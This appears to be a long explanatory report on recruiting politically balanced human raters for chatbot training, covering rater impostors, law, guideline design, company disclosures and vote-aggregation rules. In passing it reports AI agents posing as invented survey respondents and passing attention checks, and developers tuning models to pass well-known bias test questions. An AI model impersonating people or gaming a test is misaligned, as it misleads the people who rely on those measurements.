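Questions about specific policies give the most detail. Fowler and colleagues needed at least 20 per person to tell real centrists from people with unusual combinations of views. Policy questions can also expose careless applicants. One survey in their study asked separately about abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15 an hour, and someone who supports both is probably not reading. Ad Fontes Media asks about 23 topics, but a questionnaire that long is hard to justify for ten minutes of work and makes more sense for raters who will stay for months.

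Ad Fontes Media also asks analysts where their colleagues stand politically. The analysts may base their answers partly on their colleagues' ratings, in which case the answers aren't independent evidence of those colleagues' politics.

Inferring raters' politics from their past ratings takes little effort, and nobody has to answer a personal question. But it can easily become circular. Suppose a developer classifies people as right-leaning because they often mark answers as biased toward Democrats. It will then find that right-leaning raters see more bias toward Democrats, because that is how it defined the group. The developer should at least classify raters on one set of items and compare the sides on another. Even then, the groups may differ in something other than politics, such as how strict they are.

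### Raters who claim a side to get the work

Suppose 20% of a pool of workers is conservative and a developer advertises for conservatives. If 5% of the other workers falsely claim to be conservative, about 17% of those admitted are impostors. If the true share of conservatives is only 5%, nearly half are. The general formula is

impostors among those admitted = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

where p is the true share of the wanted group and f is the share of everyone else who make the false claim. In the first case this is 0.04/0.24, and in the second it is 0.0475/0.0975. The liars are no more dishonest in the second case. There are simply fewer real conservatives to outnumber them.

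*Lie for a Dime* (2017) describes this pattern, in which most screening answers are honest but most participants are impostors. In its four studies, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk misrepresented themselves even when nobody had announced the eligibility requirements. Some worked out the requirements after being turned away from a study.

Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer measured the problem directly in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation* (2017). They first surveyed about 1,100 workers on the same marketplace, when the workers had no reason to lie. They later offered the same people paid studies with entry requirements, and counted as an impostor anyone who changed an earlier answer to qualify.

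| Requirement | Qualified in the first survey | Impostors among paid participants | Implied rate of false claims (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | 74% |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | 57% |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 37% |
| Female | 49% | 25% | 32% |
| Raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 27% |
| Aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% | 11% |

The last column comes from working backward through the formula, on the assumption that honest workers were equally likely to want each study whether or not they qualified. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues report higher rates, from 49% to 89%, but they divide the impostors' share of participants by the share of the panel that didn't qualify, which doesn't give the chance that an unqualified worker lies.

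None of these requirements was political. Religious upbringing is perhaps the closest, because it is hard to check. If 27% of the non-conservatives in a pool that is 20% conservative claimed to be conservative, about half of the "conservatives" admitted would be impostors. The true rate for politics could be lower, since some people would dislike claiming to belong to the other side.

The damage depends on how impostors rate. If they are liberals who give their honest opinions, they make the sides look more alike. A real gap of 26 points would shrink to about 22 if 17% of the raters on the right were impostors, and to 13 if 49% were. If they instead rate as they think conservatives would, they could exaggerate the gap. Impostors in the pet food studies were more likely than real owners to say they bought national brands, and the researchers suspect the impostors wanted to seem knowledgeable.

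### Asking before anyone knows who is eligible

Sharpe Wessling and colleagues found that only 0–4% of participants changed their earlier answers when nothing depended on the answer. Their main remedy is therefore for the developer to first run a general survey that includes politics among many other questions, and to pay everyone who completes it. Some weeks later, the developer invites people from the side it needs, keeping the job hidden from everyone else. It should never let people retake the screening questions. In an earlier project by the same researchers, 149 of the 1,754 people who passed a screener about fast food had needed more than one attempt.

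Comparing records across jobs also helps catch false answers. Two studies on the marketplace recruited smokers over 50 and athletes under 35, and 17% of the participants in one had worker IDs that also appeared in the other, although no one could truthfully qualify for both.

A developer can estimate how many applicants are lying without identifying which ones. Medical Xpress (2019) describes a study of 2,275 people that did this with flu shots. For some participants, getting into a paid survey depended on their vaccination status. Others had no reason to lie, and their answers gave the true vaccination rate. Suppose 20% of applicants say they are conservative when their answer doesn't affect hiring, and 24% of a similar group say so when it gets them the job. The extra four points mean that about 5% of the applicants who aren't conservative (4 of every 80) are lying.

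Asking about politics in a general survey becomes less reliable if workers learn that one side is in demand, because those who expect conservatives to get more invitations can claim to be conservative. Paying every side the same rate would reduce the temptation to lie, though it would make scarce raters harder to recruit.

### Finding enough conservatives online

Conservatives are often harder to recruit than liberals. Stray and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and noticed in pilot studies that volunteers leaned liberal. For the main study they aimed for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals, using the political labels participants had previously given Prolific. The places for liberals and moderates filled within days at $2.25 per participant. They then reopened the study to conservatives only and raised the pay to $3.00.

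Raters who fill a quota may not be typical of their side. Stray and colleagues' participants were mostly women and younger than the general public. Conservatives in their thirties who are comfortable with chatbots may judge answers differently from conservatives who are 65 and attend church weekly. The developer should compare the raters on each side with people on the same side in a good national survey, on policy positions as well as age and education.

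Pew goes further by choosing households at random from postal addresses and inviting them by letter. It pays people $5 to $20 per survey, depending on how hard their group is to reach. Even so, the cumulative response rate was 3% after refusals and dropouts at every stage. A developer probably can't afford to recruit all its raters by mail, but it could use a small group recruited this way to check the ratings from a cheaper pool.

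### AI-generated applicants

Crowd workers were using language models well before today's AI agents. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers had used one on a summarization task. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered online surveys as an invented person and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

An agent like this could pose as conservative raters when a panel is short of them, and answer from a language model's stereotype of conservatives. The developer would then train its model on that stereotype while believing it had consulted the public. Asking raters about their politics early doesn't help much, because an agent can keep the same invented identity from one survey to the next.

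Stray and colleagues looked for repeated or irrelevant comments and used Prolific's tests for bots and AI-written text. They removed 51 people, fewer than 1%. The problem may have been small, or the checks may have missed the more capable agents. For raters whose labels go into training, a short video call and proof of identity seem worthwhile. Neither stops a real person from pasting the task into a chatbot afterward, so a developer might also ask a few raters to explain their past judgments live.

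### European law

In the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies. The most useful exception for a developer is explicit consent for a specified purpose, although EU or national law can rule this out in some cases. Consent must also be voluntary, and European regulators often doubt that it is when an employer asks its own staff. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* also lists an exception for research and statistics with safeguards, but a company training a commercial product may not qualify.

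The protection probably covers more than questionnaire responses, since a person's ratings of 50 answers about abortion could reveal their politics just as clearly. Britain has kept similar rules, and *Special category data*, guidance from its data protection regulator, the ICO, covers political opinions that are "inferred or otherwise" when it discusses campaign messaging. It would be prudent to store raters' names separately from their ratings and give the people who train the model only a code for each side.

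A newer law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), specifically restricts inference. It covers platforms that organize paid work and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, and many companies that supply raters would qualify. Article 7 bars these platforms from using such systems to infer political opinions, even with the worker's consent. The ban applies from the start of recruitment, covers contractors as well as employees, and extends to any work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law, so developers need to check the version in each country where their raters work.

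Inferring EU raters' politics from their past ratings therefore looks very risky. Asking them directly involves no inference and still seems possible with their explicit consent. But if an automated system selects the raters, another provision requires the platform to tell applicants beforehand which kinds of data it uses and how these affect the decision. This may conflict with the best defense against impostors. The platform might be able to disclose that politics matters without revealing which side it is short of, though a lawyer should confirm this.

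### US law

Federal employment discrimination law doesn't protect political views in private hiring, but some local laws do. Washington, D.C.'s Human Rights Act covers political affiliation, and Seattle's fair employment ordinance covers political ideology. A quota could violate such laws, because a developer that turns away a qualified liberal when the liberal places are full is rejecting that person for their politics. Local laws differ on whether they protect independent contractors, and their wording changes over time, so a developer should get legal advice for each place where it hires.

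A less risky design is to hire on skill alone, ask raters about their politics afterward in an optional question, and give the sides equal weight when combining their labels. Nobody loses a job over their opinions, and applicants have less reason to lie. The design works poorly when one side has very few raters. In a pool of 85 left-leaning and 15 right-leaning raters, each right-leaning rater's label must count nearly six times as much as a left-leaning rater's, so one careless right-leaning rater could noticeably shift the result.

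## Writing the rating guidelines and deciding what to publish

Suppose a developer hires ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning raters to judge whether chatbot answers demean people. One line of the guidelines reads, "Calling someone an illegal alien is demeaning." Raters who want to keep the job will mark every answer that contains the phrase as demeaning, whether or not they agree. If the line instead reads, "Terms that appear in US law are not demeaning," the same raters will pass the same answers. In both cases the panel is politically balanced and almost unanimous, but the model learns the opinion of whoever wrote the line.

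Guidelines that tell raters to look for only one kind of fault can also tilt the results, even if they take no position on any issue. Suppose 100 answers slant left and 100 slant right. Raters whose instructions mention only left-wing slant might catch 80 of the left-slanting answers but only 30 of the right-slanting ones, so the training data would contain more than twice as many penalties for slanting left. Changing the mix of raters would do little to fix this, because they would all be following the same instructions.

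It therefore makes sense to check the guidelines before paying for a balanced panel. One cheap check is to swap the sides in every rule and example, such as replacing "Democrat" with "Republican" or an insult to Muslims with an insult to Christians. If the guidelines' author no longer agrees with the verdict, the rule probably has a political lean, or it needs a justification that the author hasn't written down.

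### Imposing one standard or inviting raters' own views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines. *Prescriptive* guidelines ask raters to apply one standard chosen by the developer, even if they disagree with it. *Descriptive* guidelines ask raters for their own views. The researchers argue that developers should choose one kind deliberately. In their view, most datasets had ended up between the two, so the labels neither measured opinion nor reflected a consistent rule.

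To illustrate the difference, they randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had them sort the same 200 Twitter posts into hateful and not hateful.

| Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 74% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
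| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The formula for kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the first row, so the 74% there is only about 7 points above chance.

The middle row is the most useful for developers. Raters with a short definition disagreed as much as raters with none, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with brief instructions fall back on their own views. A developer who writes half a page of definitions and assumes that raters are applying them may instead be collecting the raters' personal opinions.

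High agreement shows only that raters applied the same rule, which could still be bad or one-sided. The experiment also didn't compare left-leaning and right-leaning raters, so it can't show how much of a partisan gap detailed guidelines would remove.

The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines depends on the panel's aim. Prescriptive guidelines suit a developer who already has a policy and wants a model that follows it. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of a content moderation system. For a descriptive version of the same task, it suggests dropping some of the criteria and defining hate loosely. If the developer wants to represent the public or find answers that opposing sides accept, descriptive guidelines are a better fit, because raters applying somebody else's standard can't reveal what their own side thinks.

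The choice also changes what disagreement means. Under prescriptive guidelines, two conflicting labels indicate that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear, and the developer should find out which. Under descriptive guidelines, conflicting labels may reflect a real difference in beliefs, but they can also come from carelessness, and an agreement score can't separate the two. Descriptive labels are expensive if they are supposed to represent a population, which Röttger and colleagues estimate takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item.

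Prescriptive guidelines reduce the influence of raters' politics but don't eliminate it, because no manual covers every case and raters have to use their own judgment on the rest. For this reason, Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied group of raters even when all of them apply the same standard.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes finding the gaps by having raters record the guideline behind each label. According to the paper, only one earlier project, on detecting antisemitism, had required this. The record would be especially helpful on political items. Suppose left-leaning raters cite rule 4 on 30% of answers about policing and right-leaning raters cite it on 10%. The developer then knows which rule to rewrite, whereas a difference in labels alone would show only that something was wrong.

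### Rewriting "mark biased answers"

Raters told only to "mark biased answers" have to guess what counts as bias and whether to give their own reaction or apply a standard. Suppose a user asks whether their state should help parents pay for private schools, and the model writes: "Voucher programs siphon money from public schools. Supporters claim they help poor families, but researchers have found that they lower test scores." A rater could object to this answer for at least four reasons, and a single "biased" label wouldn't show which one the rater had in mind.

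| Fault | Question for the rater | What the rater records | Possible finding in the voucher answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the evidence provided support each factual claim? | A verdict for each claim | Scores fell in some programs but not in others |
| Omission | Which arguments on the attached list are missing? | The numbers of the missing arguments | Nothing about parents who want a religious school |
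| Loaded wording | Which words would one side reject as a description of its position? | The exact words, and who would object | "Siphon" |
| Unequal treatment | Does the answer apply the same standard of evidence to each side? | The two passages that differ | "Supporters claim" but "researchers have found" |

Some of these questions involve political choices. The answer to the omission question, for example, depends on who writes the list of arguments. A fair procedure would have people on each side list their own best arguments, up to the same number, before anyone sees the model's answers. If the developer's staff wrote both lists, they might leave out an argument they had never heard.

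Loaded wording is harder to write rules for. The developer could tell the model to call each camp by the name it prefers, such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice", or to use plainer terms such as "opponents of legal abortion". Partisans will dislike either rule in some cases, so the main thing is to choose one, write it down and apply it to every issue.

Raters also need to know that unequal treatment is sometimes correct. If one side has ten good studies and the other has none, "supporters claim" may be an accurate way to introduce the second side's position. It helps if the guidelines ask about accuracy first and tell raters not to mark a difference as bias when the evidence justifies it.

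Raters can notice some unequal treatment only by comparing answers. A model might write a confident op-ed in favor of vouchers when a user asks for one, but add three warnings to an op-ed against them. A rater who sees only the second op-ed could easily think the warnings were reasonable. The developer should also show raters pairs of answers to mirrored requests and ask whether the model was equally helpful in both.

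These four questions are mostly prescriptive. A developer who wants acceptance by opposing sides should add a descriptive one, such as "Does this answer fairly include your side's perspective?" This comes close to the definition in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), under which an answer is neutral if as many people as possible on each side would call it fair to their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. I would put this question on a separate screen, so that raters don't confuse their own reaction with the developer's standard.

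Answering five questions takes much longer than answering one, so a developer could save money by asking all five only for prompts on political topics.

### Published instructions at Google and OpenAI

Google has long used outside raters to evaluate its search engine. In a typical test, a rater compares the current results for a query with the results after a proposed change. Google says the ratings measure how well its systems work and don't directly affect any page's ranking. Google kept its rater guidelines confidential until they had leaked so often that it decided to publish them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026).

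Google deals with politics mainly by holding pages on important topics, which it calls "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL), to a higher standard of evidence. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands YMYL Guidelines To Cover Election & Civic Content* explains that this category now explicitly includes election and voting information, so raters should expect those pages to be more accurate, better sourced and more up to date. This seems sensible for a page on how to register to vote, but it gives raters less help with a page that argues for a stricter registration law, where the main dispute may be over values.

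The definition of the category has changed too. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* quotes an earlier version that included topics that could harm "trust in public institutions". A rater could have taken this to mean that undermining trust is bad in itself, even when an institution deserves criticism. The newer wording refers more neutrally to topics about government, civics or society that affect people's lives. Google told Search Engine Land that the revision was a minor update.

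Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019) include a section headed "Raters Must Represent the User", and later editions tell raters not to base their ratings on their own political views. But users have political views too, so a rater representing users in a politically divided town must choose among them, and will probably imagine someone fairly similar to themselves.

OpenAI released part of its reviewer guidelines in February 2023, after users complained about political bias in ChatGPT. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the company said that under its guidelines, reviewers were not to favor any political group, and that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". The released document, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, covers "culture war" topics among others. Kopytoff (2023) reported in *'I can't answer that'* that on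 a touchy subject such as racism, ChatGPT was supposed to describe other people's viewpoints and not "judge one group as good or bad".

The rule about describing viewpoints is much more useful to a rater than the rule against favoring a group. Raters with opposite politics can usually agree on whether an answer attributes an opinion to someone, but when applying the second rule they could give opposite labels while all believing they were favoring nobody.

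OpenAI also held weekly meetings to answer its reviewers' questions. This is good practice, but it means some of the guidance was spoken, so anyone trying to reproduce the ratings from the published text alone would be missing those answers.

OpenAI's main public document is now the *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave. It consists largely of instructions to the model, so it shows what OpenAI is aiming for but not what raters receive. Under the October 2025 version, the model should answer factual questions from reliable evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a stance. An exception is "fundamental human rights violations", such as genocide and slavery, which the model should clearly call wrong.

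Those two examples are easy, but a rater would struggle to extend the exception to other cases. Many opponents of abortion think it violates the right to life, and many supporters of abortion rights think a ban violates women's rights. If raters decided for themselves what counts as a fundamental violation, those on each side would want the model to condemn the other's position. Whoever writes the guidelines therefore has to make the political decision of which issues fall under the exception and specify them for raters.

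Under the same version, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures conflict when a view is popular but has little evidence behind it. Acceptance also depends on which population is considered. About half of Americans support the death penalty, while most countries have abolished it in law or in practice. A developer using this principle as a rater guideline would have to specify whose acceptance counts and what to do when acceptance and evidence conflict.

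OpenAI lets outside companies that build on its models override the default. In one example, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, so the correct answer is a one-sided argument. Raters therefore need to see the instructions the model received, or they would mark this answer as a failure.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since then. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters for political prompts because people often build a disputed claim into a question ("Why did the governor cover up the crime figures?"). The current version, dated October 29, 2026, keeps objectivity as the default, lets the model take a side when someone asks it to, and tells it not to say what it thinks people want to hear (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook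 around five core values*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the spec.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The criticism is relevant to rater guidelines, because raters learn nothing new from an example in which an answer calls all Republicans stupid. They need borderline examples, with the reason for each verdict.

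### Press reports on xAI's tutors

Google and OpenAI chose to publish the documents above. Outsiders know about the instructions at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, mostly from journalists who obtained internal material. xAI calls its raters "tutors". In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. It reported that a training document told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" when they worked on Grok, the company's chatbot.

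The part of the document that Business Insider quoted defined wokeness as being "aware of and actively attentive to important societal facts and issues". By that definition, a tutor could flag an answer for paying attention to important societal facts. Tutors presumably relied instead on the everyday political meaning of the word, which varies from person to person.

CBS News reported two more rules. Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and it should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. The CBS News report summarizes Business Insider's investigation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

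The rule about both sides resembles one in OpenAI's October 2025 version, which also warned against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing perspective exists. Both companies' rules are reasonable, but they depend heavily on whoever decides which debates have only one reasonable side.

The reported instruction about "woke ideology" is more troubling because it names only one side's faults. Unless the full document has a matching instruction about right-wing slant, this one would have the effect described at the start of this section. xAI could reply that other chatbots lean left and that it is correcting a known problem. That would be a good defense if the company had measured the lean, told tutors how far to correct it, and checked afterward for a lean in the other direction, but the published reports don't show whether it did.

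xAI does publish some of the instructions it gives directly to Grok. They are easy to confuse with the tutors' instructions, but they reach the finished model without passing through a rater. In July 2025 the company told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok afterward posted antisemitic comments, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes. Czopek considers Grok's training and instructions, along with the material it draws on, likely contributors. Outsiders could read the instruction and look at its timing, but they had no way to examine how tutors' ratings might have contributed.

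### What developers disclose about their raters

The most detailed disclosure by a leading developer is still the InstructGPT paper of 2022. Ouyang and colleagues sent their raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 responded. Of the respondents, around three-quarters were under 35, and about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The paper also included the instructions that raters followed.

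The survey didn't ask about politics, and an American left–right scale would have fitted only about three of the respondents anyway. The others may have had firm views on Philippine or Bangladeshi politics but no strong views on American issues such as the Second Amendment. A developer that uses an international workforce first needs to know whether its raters belong to any of the sides it wants to balance.

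In its 2023 post, OpenAI said it was working to share aggregated demographic information about its reviewers, because their backgrounds could also be a source of bias. It does not appear to have published that information.

System cards, which developers publish alongside new models, would be an obvious place for this information. They typically contain many pages of test results but very little about raters. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, for example, mentioned that workers from data platforms chose between answers and tested the model's safety, but gave no breakdown of who they were. Developers have disclosed more about automated tests of their models' political bias.

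No major AI developer appears to publish the political leanings of the people who rate its current models, how often left-leaning and right-leaning raters disagreed, or whether it tried to balance the two groups. Outsiders can't tell whether developers keep this information private or never collected it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores developers on what they disclose, hasn't filled the gap. Its first edition, in 2023, covered raters' wages, locations and instructions, but not their politics. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* examined whether xAI explains how it uses data from its customers. The company's privacy policy says it may collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and use them to improve its service, but the reviewers concluded that xAI hadn't directly explained the role of such data in training.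 Outsiders therefore can't rule out that ratings from a politically lopsided group of users are helping to train Grok.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about the rules themselves. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the passages where they didn't. Other developers should do something similar, but to learn whether its rules are neutral, a developer needs separate figures for each political side, because overall agreement can hide a partisan split. If 90% of left-leaning and 60% of right-leaning respondents accept a rule, a sample with equal numbers of each shows 75% support.

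### US rules on neutral AI for federal agencies

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order limits federal agencies to language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It applies to what agencies buy, so it doesn't bind companies that sell nothing to the government.

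The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued detailed guidance, Memorandum M-26-04, on December 11, 2025. Agencies must obtain enough information from vendors to judge whether a model complies. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* lists the minimum:

- an acceptable use policy;
- model, system or data cards;
- resources for the people who will use the model;
- a way for those users to give feedback.

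The guidance also directs vendors to measure political bias in their models and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner.

None of the four minimum items specifically requires a vendor to disclose who rated its model or what instructions the raters were given. A vendor could include this in a data card or leave it out. The feedback requirement relies on users who choose to complain, and they may not be typical. Agencies therefore get some evidence under the rules about how a model behaves, but little about how it came to behave that way.

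An agency that buys through a reseller may get even less information. OMB acknowledges, as quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), that what is available then depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate. OMB also told agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Agencies can still ask for rater guidelines, which are much less sensitive.

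The guidance also covers existing contracts, which agencies should modify where necessary. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their internal policies. In May 2026, the Energy Department's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) turned the memo into mandatory rules for the department's own purchases, including documentation standards and contract terms. The order and the memo appear to remain in force in December 2026, but there is little public evidence of how strictly agencies apply them.

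As a rating guideline, the order has the same flaw as the instruction reported at xAI. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology that models must avoid, and gives no equivalent example from the right. Supporters can cite real failures, including an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. But a contractor reading the order would learn to worry much more about left-wing slant than right-wing slant. The administration could easily have added an example of right-wing bias, which would have made the neutrality principle more credible.

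### Arguments for and against publication

The best argument for publishing guidelines is that people can then challenge them. Röttger and colleagues make this point about prescriptive guidelines, which put the developer's chosen standard in writing. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI similarly argues that public rules give more people something concrete to examine, question and improve. If a company says only that its raters are "neutral", critics have nothing specific to correct and defenders have nothing to cite.

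Publication also lets an outside group replicate the ratings by giving the same answers and guidelines to its own balanced panel and comparing the labels. If the labels matched, critics would have much less reason to blame the politics of the developer's raters. The outside group would need the guidelines' exact wording, because a different definition can shift ratings considerably, as Wessel and colleagues found for linguistic bias.

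A company may not be able to keep its guidelines secret, because thousands of contractors may read them and some will talk to journalists. Röttger and colleagues mention the 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021. After a leak, the public often sees the most embarrassing excerpts without the surrounding text. xAI may be in this position now, and publishing the full document would be the simplest way to answer the charge that its instructions are one-sided.

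The main practical objection to publishing rating guidelines is that people may game them. Search Engine Journal's article on Google's election rules includes advice to website owners on how to adapt their pages. Some of these changes are harmless or even helpful, as when a site adds better sources, but other sites may learn to imitate the signs of reliability without being reliable.

For chatbots, the greater danger is that developers will train on the test. One fairly well-known test question is whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to prevent a nuclear war. OpenAI included this question in its 2025 Model Spec, with "Yes" as the correct answer. Business Insider found a version about Caitlyn Jenner among xAI's sample prompts, and the executive order cites a model's wrong answer to the question as evidence of bias. Any reasonably careful developer will now make sure its model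 passes, so a correct answer is little evidence of the model's neutrality on anything else. The solution is to publish the rules and some worked examples, but keep the test questions secret and replace them regularly.

Raters also need protection from harassment. Someone who marked a politician's claim as false could receive threats if their name became public. Publishing totals instead of names removes most of this risk, but some remains when groups are small. In the InstructGPT survey, several nationalities had a single respondent. If the paper had also broken down political views by nationality, colleagues could have worked out those respondents' views. A developer should combine small groups before publishing, perhaps with a minimum of ten people per group.

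Companies may also object that guidelines are trade secrets. This objection is weak for general principles, given that OpenAI has placed its Model Spec in the public domain, where any competitor can copy it, though OpenAI notes that the public version may not contain every detail. The objection is stronger for a long manual of difficult cases that took years to compile. A developer with such a manual could publish the political sections in full and let an independent auditor read the rest in confidence.

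A further objection, which I find harder to answer, is that voluntary disclosure could hurt the more careful companies. A developer that reveals that 60% of its raters lean left will face hostile headlines, while a developer that never asked its raters about politics has nothing to reveal. NewsGuard publishes its criteria and has still spent much of the past two years in conflict with regulators. Common reporting rules would help, because every developer would have to publish the same figures at the same time. The federal purchasing rules could require this if OMB added raters to its minimum list.

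The case for publishing the guidelines seems strong, and most objections are to publishing test questions or personal details. The case for publishing the raters' political makeup is also good, as long as the groups are large enough and each side's results appear next to its number of raters.

### What a useful disclosure contains

- The complete guidelines on political topics, including worked examples and answers to raters' questions, with the dates when each version was in use
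- For each question, whether raters applied the developer's standard or gave their own view
- Who wrote the guidelines, and whether people from opposing sides tested them
- The number of raters, their countries and their political leanings, with the exact wording of the question about politics
- How the developer recruited, screened and paid raters, including any test of agreement with its own staff
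- Each side's results separately, and the topics on which the sides differed most
- How the developer combined the labels, and whether it used them for training, testing or both
- What it has withheld, and why

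## Combining ratings from people who disagree

An *aggregation rule* is the procedure a developer uses to combine the raters' separate labels into one result. Two reasonable rules can produce different results from the same labels.

Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and the model writes three answers. The table shows the share of raters on each side who approve of each answer, using invented figures, followed by the answer's score under four rules. Bold marks each rule's winner.

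| Answer | Left | Right | Mean, 70% left panel | Mean, equal weight per side | Less satisfied side | Left × right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | **0.755** | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.740 | **0.700** | 0.60 | **0.480** |
| C | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.674 | 0.670 | **0.66** | 0.449 |

### Majority vote and averages

Majority vote is the simplest rule. If raters approve or reject each answer separately, all three answers pass on the 70% left panel. The developer then has three identical labels and no record that most right-leaning raters reject A. If raters pick a favorite instead, and every left-leaning rater picks A, then A wins on any panel with a left-leaning majority, whether the right-leaning minority is 1% or 49%.

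Majority vote is fine when the minority has made mistakes. It is a poor rule for contested judgments, but *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the typical way to prepare training labels.

Averaging keeps more information, because any change in either side's approval changes the score, but the winner depends on the makeup of the panel. With these figures, A wins if more than two-thirds of the raters lean left, B wins if between one-third and two-thirds do, and C wins below that. If the 70% panel had 100 raters, replacing four left-leaning raters with right-leaning ones would change the winner from A to B.

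A reweighted mean removes this sensitivity by fixing each side's influence in advance. With equal weights, B wins however many people from each side sign up. But a large gain on one side can still outweigh a serious loss on the other. An answer with approval of 1.00 on the left and 0.45 on the right would average 0.725 and beat B, even though most right-leaning raters reject it.

### The voting rule inside ordinary preference training

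*Distributional Preference Learning* proved that ordinary preference training ranks answers by Borda count, which is their average share of wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes that raters compare randomly chosen pairs and that the reward model can give each answer its own score.

Suppose all left-leaning raters rank the three answers A, B, C and all right-leaning raters rank them C, B, A. On the 70% left panel, A wins 70% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, so its Borda count is 0.70. B gets 0.50 and C gets 0.30. On a balanced panel, every comparison is a tie and all three answers get 0.50. The equal-weight mean favored B, but the comparisons can't show this because they record only which answer a rater prefers, not by how much.

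The paper illustrates the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose each of the 20% of users with low incomes gains 10 points from the information, and each of the other 80% loses one point because it annoys them. The average benefit is 1.2 points per user, but four in five raters vote against the information, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. A developer who wants to know how strongly raters feel has to ask them, for example with a five-point approval scale.

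Another odd property of Borda count is that an answer nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose a panel is 60% left-leaning and the Borda counts for A, B and C are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, so A wins. If the panel also ranks D, a slightly worse version of B that everyone places just below it, B wins every comparison with D. This raises B's count to 0.67 while A's stays at 0.60, so B now wins, although no rater has changed their mind. The developer's own model usually writes the answers that raters compare, so a model that produces many weak variations on one type of answer could tilt the result toward the best answer of that type.

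Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, left-leaning raters could put A back in front by claiming to prefer D to B. Doing this takes some coordination and knowledge of the rule, so it is probably a bigger concern with politically motivated volunteers than with paid workers who see one pair at a time.

### Keeping every label

A developer can also store each rater's labels separately and decide later how to combine them. Researchers call this *perspectivism*, because it treats disagreement as information. It takes little extra work, and it lets the developer calculate every column of the table from the same data. Items on which the rules produce different winners are good candidates for closer review.

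Storing the labels isn't enough to protect a minority; the model also has to learn something about the disagreement. Gordon and colleagues point out that a model with one output per item will still tend to fit the largest group's opinions, because that reduces its average error the most.

*Distributional Preference Learning* trains the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The researchers tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without showing the model which standard each rater had used. The method detected that the labels mixed different standards, and scoring each answer by the low end of its range made the reward model less likely to favor harmful answers.

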